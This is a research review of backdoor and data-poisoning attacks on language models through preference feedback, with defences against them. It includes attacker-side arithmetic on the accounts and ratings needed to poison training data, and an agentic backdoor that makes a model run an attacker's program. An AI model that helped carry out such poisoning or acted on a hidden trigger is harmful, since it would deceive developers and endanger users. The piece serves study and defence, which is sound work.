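Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. A second copy, trained on these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the question mentioned Michael.

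The team then added 100,000 similar lists from a copy that had received no such instruction. The prompts for these lists used other names or none. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for equally long still produced no German, so the extra training time was not the cause.

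Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists helped the model to tell which feature mattered. In the poisoned data, the task of continuing a list always appeared together with the name, so nothing showed which of them went with German. The clean data contained the same task without the name or any influence of the German instruction, which left the name as the distinguishing feature. A simple regression model expresses the idea:

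strength of the backdoor = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + q · C))

P is the number of poisoned examples and C is the number of clean ones. The quantity q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constant a describes how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task, and c describes how hard it is to train it to link the behaviour to the trigger. c is much larger than a.

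As similar clean data accumulates, the last term shrinks towards zero and the strength approaches 1/(1 + c/P), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. With c = 1,500, the value Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, the limit is 0.25 for 500 poisoned examples and 0.77 for 5,000.

The formula leaves out at least one important effect. At very low poisoning rates, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again once batches (the groups of examples used for each update) averaged fewer than one poisoned example. The type of clean data also mattered. When the team replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the model never answered in German.

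Most of these experiments used an unusual kind of poison, with no visible sign of the behaviour it taught, but Clarke and colleagues saw the same effect with old-fashioned bird names and in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Honest refusals without a trigger could therefore help a model learn exactly when to comply, even as they train it against complying in general. It is unclear which effect would be stronger in preference training. The most direct test would be to keep a set of triggered comparisons fixed while adding more and more honest comparisons about harmful requests, but none of these teams did this.

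### Why no single number applies

Even when the absolute number of poisoned examples decides whether an attack works, the number needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. Making a model write gibberish after a trigger is simple. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attempted the harder task of making an agent download and run an attacker's program whenever a certain trigger appeared.

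They poisoned 0.1 percent of a pretraining set of 100 billion tokens. The poisoned part was about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much text as in the 250 documents of the gibberish attack. The models then went through clean SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model still produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of prompts, compared with only 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string of characters. Success fell steeply at lower poisoning rates but was still above zero at 0.0005 percent.

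Difficulty explains only part of the difference between the two studies. Hu and colleagues tested their agents after further training on clean data, and in practice a pretraining attack would have to remain effective after such training. When Souly and colleagues gave their German-speaking GPT-3.5 just 100 examples of German questions answered in English, the attack's success rate fell below 30 percent.

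The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. In the German experiment, when Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate to 16 times its lowest setting, the number needed for 80 percent success fell from 90 to 20. Near the threshold, success also depends on chance. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same mixture, changing only the random seed, and the success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent.

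The order of the data can also determine whether an attack succeeds. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, later training on clean data eventually reduced the attack's success almost to zero. Cursor, for example, updates its model every few hours on fresh feedback, so an attacker might have to keep submitting dishonest feedback to maintain the behaviour. If a developer stores votes for months and shuffles them before training, the attacker's timing matters much less.

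An attacker who can poison more than one training stage may need fewer poisoned examples in total, as Sanderson and colleagues found when they split them between SFT and DPO. A chat user who can only vote usually can't do this.

### From poisoned examples to ratings

All these figures count examples that reach training, but an attacker may have to submit many more. The expected number is

poisoned examples = accounts × ratings per account × chance that a rating is used

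If each poisoned rating has a 1 percent chance of entering the training data, an attacker needs about 20,000 ratings to get 200 poisoned examples in. The table below varies that chance and assumes that each account submits 600 ratings, or 20 a day for 30 days. The chances and the account activity are invented. The target of 200 represents an attack that depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples, and the target of 500,000 represents one that needs 5 percent of ten million comparisons.

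| Chance that a rating is used | Ratings for 200 examples | Accounts for 200 examples | Ratings for 500,000 examples | Accounts for 500,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 1 | 500,000 | 834 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 4 | 5 million | 8,334 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 34 | 50 million | 83,334 |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 334 | 500 million | 833,334 |

One determined person could perhaps run 34 accounts. Running 83,334 would take a large organisation, and the accounts would be much harder to hide. The two targets differ by a factor of 2,500, which is larger than the effect of changing the chance from 100 to 0.1 percent.

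The table also leaves out the attempts needed to get the model to produce a bad answer that the attacker can rate. If the attacker used only upvotes and obtained the false statement as often as Hillel and colleagues did from GPT-5, 20,000 ratings would require about 46,500 conversations.

### How the size of the training set changes the effort

The chance that a rating is used for training may fall as a product becomes more popular. Suppose a developer collects ten million ratings and picks 100,000 at random for training. Each rating has a 1 percent chance of being picked, so an attacker needs 20,000 ratings to get 200 into the training set. If the developer collects 100 million ratings but still picks 100,000, the chance falls to 0.1 percent and the attacker needs 200,000 ratings.

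In both cases the attacker has to supply 0.2 percent of all the votes collected. So the attacker's effort can depend on the share of votes that are poisoned, even if the model is sensitive only to the absolute number of poisoned examples. Attacking a popular product takes little effort relative to the product's size only if its developer trains on more votes as more come in.

However, developers rarely select ratings that randomly. Han and colleagues deliberately over-represented messages with a heart. A developer who looks for votes on unusual subjects might also select an attacker's ratings more often than average.

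Selection can also keep or discard an attacker's ratings as a group. If a developer selected each of an attacker's 20,000 ratings independently with a 1 percent chance, the number selected would be between about 172 and 228 in 95 percent of cases. But if the ratings come from similar conversations, a filter that rejects one may reject almost all of them. A 1 percent average could then mean that the attack usually contributes nothing and occasionally contributes thousands of examples.

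An outsider can't do this calculation for ChatGPT or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the number of votes they receive, the fraction they use, any limit on votes per account, or the size of their preference datasets. The result would also depend on the number of training passes and the learning rate. Without these figures, an attacker may have to wait for the next model to find out whether 20,000 ratings were enough.

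## Detecting and limiting poisoned feedback

Developers can act against poisoned feedback when users vote, when engineers choose the training data, during training, or afterwards. When a vote arrives, the developer can see the account, the time and the network address, but not how the vote will affect a model. After training, the developer can study the model's behaviour but may be unable to connect it to any voter. Anthropic, for example, removes the link to a user's ID before using feedback, so it would have to check accounts before that step.

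### When users vote

#### Limits on each account

A developer can cap how many ratings from each account enter a training set. With a cap of 20, an attacker who needs 200 poisoned examples has to run at least 10 accounts, and one who needs 2,127 has to run at least 107. The cap would stop most lone vandals, but not a company with a few hundred willing employees or someone who can buy accounts in bulk.

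This protection would disadvantage honest people in small groups. If five people supply most of the ratings in a rarely written language, a cap discards most of the developer's information about the model's answers in that language. The developer could exempt subjects and languages with few raters, but those are the ones where an attacker needs the fewest votes.

None of the public descriptions from Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic mentions such a cap.

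#### Checks for coordinated voting

Fake accounts may be detectable because they vote alike. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests watching for accounts that vote unusually fast, ratings that arrive at fixed intervals, and sudden shifts within one group of users, such as a 400 percent rise in one region's five-star ratings for a single tool. It also suggests checking whether less safe answers are earning better ratings than safer ones.

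Their position paper does not test these checks. The timing checks would probably catch simple voting software, but an attacker can make the software vote at irregular hours from many places. The safety check is harder to evade because it does not depend on who is voting, and it suits attacks that reward a model for complying with harmful requests. It would miss votes for answers about an invented animal or a soft drink, since neither answer is unsafe.

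These checks can also flag sincere feedback. If 5,000 members of a patients' group downvote dismissive answers on the same evening, their votes look much like a botnet's. So do honest users' votes when an update breaks the product in one country. A developer who deletes suspicious votes automatically will sometimes delete the most useful complaints, so it seems better to have a person review the votes first.

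#### A second person's judgement

In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the same annotator writes the prompt and chooses between the answers. Splitting these jobs between people makes the attack much harder. Suppose 5 percent of annotators collude, everyone does the same amount of work, and the developer assigns prompts to raters at random. The colluders then rate only 5 percent of the prompts that contain the trigger. In a set of 42,537 comparisons, they would label about 106 triggered prompts, and honest raters would label the other 2,020 or so. The reward model would then learn from the honest labels that the trigger makes no difference.

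A chat user both asks the question and rates the reply, so a developer cannot split the jobs in this way. But the developer can send the prompt and reply to an independent rater and use that person's judgement instead of the user's, much as Meta does.

Independent rating would stop most votes that reward openly harmful answers. It would less reliably stop the false claims about the "wag", because either reply to the attacker's random-choice prompt follows the instruction, and a rater who judges only obedience could accept the false one. Stopping these claims would require raters to check the facts or the developer to discard prompts that ask for a random choice. A rater who isn't a programmer could also miss one insecure setting in a long program. Independent rating would not affect attacks that use only prompts, since they involve no votes.

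Independent rating is expensive, reduces privacy, and shifts influence from users to raters. A user with a rare illness may be the only person in the process who can tell that an answer about it is wrong. If an annotator who has never heard of the illness overrules that user, the best evidence about the answer is left out of the model's training.

### In the dataset

#### Why harmful prompts don't stand out

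A filter that removed every harmful prompt would make a safety dataset useless. Developers collect these prompts on purpose to teach the model which answers to avoid, so the dataset also has to contain harmful answers, which honest comparisons label "rejected". A poisoned comparison contains the same kinds of text, and often differs from an honest one only in which answer is labeled "chosen" and in a word or two of the prompt.

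Looking for labels that seem wrong does not help much either. A developer might train a reward model on trusted data and flag every label that differs from its prediction. If the model matches honest labels 73 percent of the time, like the unpoisoned 7B model in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, and an attacker has poisoned a random 5 percent of the 42,537 comparisons, this would flag about 1,550 poisoned labels and 10,900 honest ones. Only one flagged label in eight would be poisoned, or about one in 75 at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent. Deleting every flagged label would remove more than a quarter of the honest data, and people who disagree with the trusted raters would lose the most.

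#### Filters from image classification

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested several filters developed mainly for image classifiers. They used DPO models trained with 5 percent of the comparisons poisoned by a trigger.

One filter relies on embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent its input. In image classifiers, poisoned examples tend to lie far out along the direction in which the embeddings vary most, so removing the most extreme examples removes much of the poison. But in Mistral 7B, the poisoned comparisons did not separate from the clean ones this way.

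Another filter groups examples by their gradients, the changes each would make to the model's weights. Poisoned images often form small, isolated groups. In a Llama 7B model, the only mostly poisoned groups contained one to five comparisons each, so deleting them would have made almost no difference.

The team also tried removing the 10 percent of comparisons with the highest loss, but this missed most of the poison, whether the attacker had chosen the comparisons at random, by gradient or by DPO score. The filter was meant to catch poisoned labels that the model fits badly because they contradict the rest of the data.

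Removing comparisons with a low loss worked better against one kind of attack, catching about 60 percent of the poison that the attacker had selected by DPO score but little of the other two kinds. This is probably because the trigger had made the labels of the first kind easy to learn. The attacker had picked the comparisons where a clean model most strongly favoured the human choice, and once the trigger reversed the model's preferences, the model favoured the attacker's choice just as strongly.

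Even removing 60 percent of the poisoned comparisons is probably not enough. If 5 percent of the dataset is poisoned, or 2,127 comparisons, about 850 would remain, which is 2 percent of the original dataset. The same attack had a strong effect on Mistral 7B with only 1 percent poisoned. The filter would also remove the clearest honest comparisons, which have a low loss because the model has learned them well.

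In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, the conference version of the study, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) conclude that these attacks can evade existing anomaly detection methods. That conclusion is a little broad, since they tested only a few borrowed methods, each on a single model. But their results are good evidence that filters for images don't automatically work on preference data.

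#### Looking inside the reward model

A newer method ranks comparisons by what a reward model detects in the answers. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates another network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, such as the presence of discriminatory content. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on safety comparisons, then train the autoencoder to describe the reward model's activity with 16,384 possible features, of which only 64 are active at a time.
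2. Find the features whose activity differs most between chosen and rejected answers.
3. Have GPT-4o rate how relevant each of these is to safety, and keep those with the top rating. This left 32 features.
4. Score each comparison by how much safer the chosen answer looks than the rejected one, judging by these features and allowing for length.

A low score suggests that the label favours the less safe answer. Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring comparisons from a set of about 102,000, trained new reward models on the rest, and tested them on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

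| Comparisons removed | 1B model, random removal | 1B model, lowest scores | 3B model, random removal | 3B model, lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 92.30 | 94.86 | 94.86 |
| 4% | 92.97 | 94.20 | 94.32 | 96.46 |
| 10% | 91.22 | 93.42 | 94.05 | 95.76 |

The gains of 1.9 and 1.6 points at 4 percent removal are modest, given that random removal changed the smaller model's score by up to 1.1 points. Removing more shrank the benefit, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the loss of rare but informative borderline cases. Some of those cases probably come from honest users with minority preferences. People who want frank answers about drugs or sexual health may vote for text that activates the "unsafe" features, and the filter would remove those votes early.

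Shi and colleagues tested this filter on ordinary datasets, not on planted poison, but they did use the same scores to design an attack. Flipping the labels on the 0.5 percent of comparisons with the highest scores lowered the 1B model's safety score from 92.30 to 83.11, while random flips at the same rate did no damage. In principle, the filter should be good at undoing this attack if the attacker has flipped only a small minority of the labels, because swapping the two answers reverses the sign of a comparison's score and moves it from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The filter would not detect votes about invented facts or brands, which are unrelated to the 32 features.

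#### Testing groups of votes

Every poisoned prompt contains the same trigger, which is the attacker's most obvious weakness, but judging comparisons one at a time doesn't exploit it. A developer could instead take all the prompts that contain a given word and count how often a trusted reward model agrees with their labels. A model that is right 73 percent of the time should agree with about 155 of 212 honest labels, but with only about 57 if the word is the trigger "SUDO" and an attacker has flipped all 212. Chance would rarely move the count by more than 20, so the trigger would stand out even in a search through tens of thousands of words.

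This is only arithmetic, and it assumes that the trigger is a word or phrase the developer can search for. It would not work well against the varied angry sentences that Dutta and colleagues used, and it would not catch votes about the wag, because a trusted reward model can't reliably score statements about an animal that doesn't exist.

The test would also flag honest communities. If people who use a particular dialect word disagree with the trusted raters about what makes a good answer, their word will look like a trigger. As with coordinated voting, a person should read the flagged prompts before anyone deletes them. Pathmanathan and colleagues recommend checking prompts for tampering when collecting preferences, because attacks without a trigger need much more data.

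### During training

#### Separate data for separate stages

The attackers in *Best-of-Venom* poisoned both the example answers for SFT and the comparisons for the reward model. Baumgärtner and colleagues then tested what would happen with a clean reward model by having one choose the best of the poisoned policies' answers to each prompt.

After SFT and after the first round of rejection sampling, the clean model chose few answers that mentioned the attacker's target, even though such answers were available and the poisoned reward model preferred them. The clean model chose them regularly only when most of the policy's answers mentioned the target, because few alternatives remained.

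Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend training the reward model on data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the SFT data. Their evidence is indirect, since they did not train a policy on the clean reward model's choices. But Sanderson and colleagues found a similar result in the reverse case, where the SFT data was clean and poisoning only the reward model failed to plant a backdoor through PPO.

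Separation does little for a developer who uses DPO, which has no separate reward model, and it can't stop an attacker who contributes to both sources. It also gives trusted raters more say over what counts as a good answer. If those raters are mostly from one country, users elsewhere lose influence even though nobody suspects them of poisoning.

A developer can also take PPO prompts from a trusted source to keep a secret trigger out of that stage. This would not help against attacks without a trigger, because the poisoned reward model would still score the answers to ordinary prompts. The policy would also train on fewer questions from unusual users.

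Some tasks allow automatic checks to replace user votes, but attackers can still poison the training. Sanderson and colleagues cite work in which attackers were able to do this because untrusted computers were generating the model's answers.

#### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Some training methods correct for wrong labels instead of looking for them. Suppose a fraction p of honest people prefer one answer, and each label has the same chance e of being flipped by mistake. The share of labels that favour the answer is then

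observed share = (1 − e) · p + e · (1 − p)

A developer who knows e can work backwards:

p = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

If 10 percent of labels are wrong and 74 percent favour an answer, the true share favouring it is 80 percent. A loss function can include the same correction.

The correction fails against a secret trigger because the errors are not random. The error rate is 100 percent on prompts that contain the trigger and close to zero elsewhere. Suppose the attacker has poisoned 5 percent of the data and the developer sets e to 5 percent. On triggered prompts, every label favours the harmful answer, and the formula returns an impossible share of about 106 percent, which pushes training slightly further towards that answer.

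Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, point out that earlier robust methods deal mainly with random mistakes or shifts in people's preferences. They propose Trim-K, a version of DPO for labels that an attacker has chosen to flip. Each flip shifts the gradient of a log-linear policy by a fixed amount, and the size of this shift does not depend on which answer won. A developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage each flip could do, without knowing which labels are false. Trim-K deletes the K comparisons that could do the most damage if flipped.

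#### What Trim-K guarantees

Let N be the number of comparisons, S the combined impact of the K deleted ones, and d the largest impact of any that remain. However the attacker chooses the flips, the gradient from the trimmed data differs from the gradient that the complete, honest dataset would have given by at most

(K · d + S) / N + K · d / (N − K)

The first part covers the honest information lost by deleting comparisons, and the second covers any flips that survive. The guarantee has several conditions:

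- The attacker flips at most K labels and changes nothing else, so it does not cover a trigger added to the prompts.
- The policy is log-linear, which language models are not.
- The weights stay within a fixed distance of the starting model throughout training.

The formula limits the damage but does not show that trimming is better than using ordinary DPO on all the data. With ordinary DPO, K flips could change the gradient by at most S/N, which already appears in the Trim-K limit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not rank the methods, so the case for Trim-K depends on experiments.

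They trained log-linear policies on 160,000 Reddit comparisons with 30 percent of the labels flipped, which they describe as a stress test and not an estimate of real attacks. They measured the KL divergence between each policy and one trained on honest labels. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest impact, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This was the ideal case for Trim-K, because it deleted exactly the comparisons that the attacker had flipped. A softer version, which gives these comparisons less weight instead of deleting them, reduced the divergence to 0.064.

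Trimming helped much less against an attack designed to steer the model towards a particular policy. Trimming combined with a penalty for moving away from the starting model gave a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

The method can delete a lot of honest data. If the attacker flips 30 percent of the labels at random and the developer deletes 48,000 comparisons, about 33,600 of them will be honest. Yang and colleagues found that the losses from their defences could outweigh the effect of a smaller attack. The developer also has to guess K, and a guess that is too low voids the guarantee, while one that is too high wastes data. Because the method ranks comparisons only by possible impact, it could delete most of the feedback on a rare subject.

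#### Limiting each rater's influence

Developers can also combine people's ratings in a way that makes lying pointless, such as by taking the median instead of the average. If eight people give an answer 8 out of 10 and a ninth gives it 0 to lower its score as much as possible, the average drops to 7.1 but the median stays at 8.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this idea to training. It calls a method strategyproof if no rater can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences, and defines a weaker version in which a rater can gain only a little by doing so. It measures how much this protection worsens the resulting policy by comparing how well that policy serves people on average with how well the best possible policy would.

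The definition assumes that each rater is a separate person and that the raters represent the population the model serves. Fake accounts break both assumptions, and someone with nine accounts could control the median in the example. A developer also needs several people's views on similar questions, which is easier to arrange with paid annotators than with chat users. Even when it works, a rule based on the median doesn't measure how strongly people feel. If 40 percent of users find an answer insulting and the rest find it fine, the median rating is "fine".

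### After training

#### Searching for the trigger

A developer who suspects a backdoor can search for a string that makes the model misbehave. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find such strings. The organisers used Rando and Tramèr's method to poison 25 percent of the training comparisons for each of five LLaMA-2 7B chatbots, and gave each chatbot its own trigger. For each chatbot, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible when added to any prompt. A clean reward model judged the answers.

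Nobody could try every possible string, because there are about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens alone. The organisers received 12 valid entries. Each score in the table is the sum of the reward model's average scores for the five chatbots, and lower scores mean more harmful answers.

| Strings added to the prompts | Total score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Third-placed team's | −20.4 |
| Second-placed team's | −29.7 |
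| Winning team's | −33.4 |
| Real triggers | −37.7 |

The winners closed 91 percent of the gap between the score with no trigger and the score with the real triggers. The second-placed team found one trigger exactly and got another right except for one exclamation mark.

The five models had started from the same base model, so both teams compared how each one represented individual tokens. In the model trained on a given trigger, the representations of that trigger's tokens differed unusually strongly from those in the other models. For four of the models, this comparison narrowed the winners' search from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. Most developers could not use this shortcut because, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge, they are unlikely to have several versions of a model poisoned with different triggers.

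A developer has the model from before preference training and could compare the tokens with that model's. But common words in the new data would also shift, and they would be harder to rule out without sister models trained on the same words. The third-placed team repeatedly changed and recombined candidate strings instead of comparing models. It kept the strings that made harmful replies more likely and got 65 percent of the way to the real triggers' score.

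The contest was easier than a real investigation in other ways. The contestants knew that every model had a backdoor, roughly how long the trigger was, and that it contained no spaces. The poisoning rate was five times what the attack needs, and Rando and colleagues leave open whether the methods would work at lower rates. A search for short strings might also miss a trigger such as a date, a subject or an angry tone.

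Even a search that finds a string that triggers harmful answers can miss the attacker's trigger. For one model, the winners found a string that produced more harmful answers than the real trigger and shared no tokens with it. A developer who trained the model to ignore that string might believe the problem was solved while the attacker's trigger still worked. Searching for triggers doesn't harm honest users, though, since it removes none of their feedback.

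#### Training again on clean data

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor even if nobody knows the trigger. It almost disabled the backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted during SFT, and later poisoning mostly failed to restore it. However, the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining survived further training on clean data.

These researchers could measure the result because they knew the trigger. A backdoored model behaves well on ordinary prompts both before and after the extra training, so a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell from those prompts whether the backdoor is gone. Clean training can also overwrite what the model learned from honest users, and what it learned from small groups is most at risk because it rests on fewer examples.

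If the developer has identified the poisoned ratings, a safer remedy is to go back to a version of the model that was not trained on them and retrain it without them. This requires a record of which ratings were used to train each version. To find the rest of an attacker's ratings, the developer also needs a record of which ratings came from the same account. A developer that deletes the account records to protect users' privacy may be able to remove only the ratings that look suspicious on their own.
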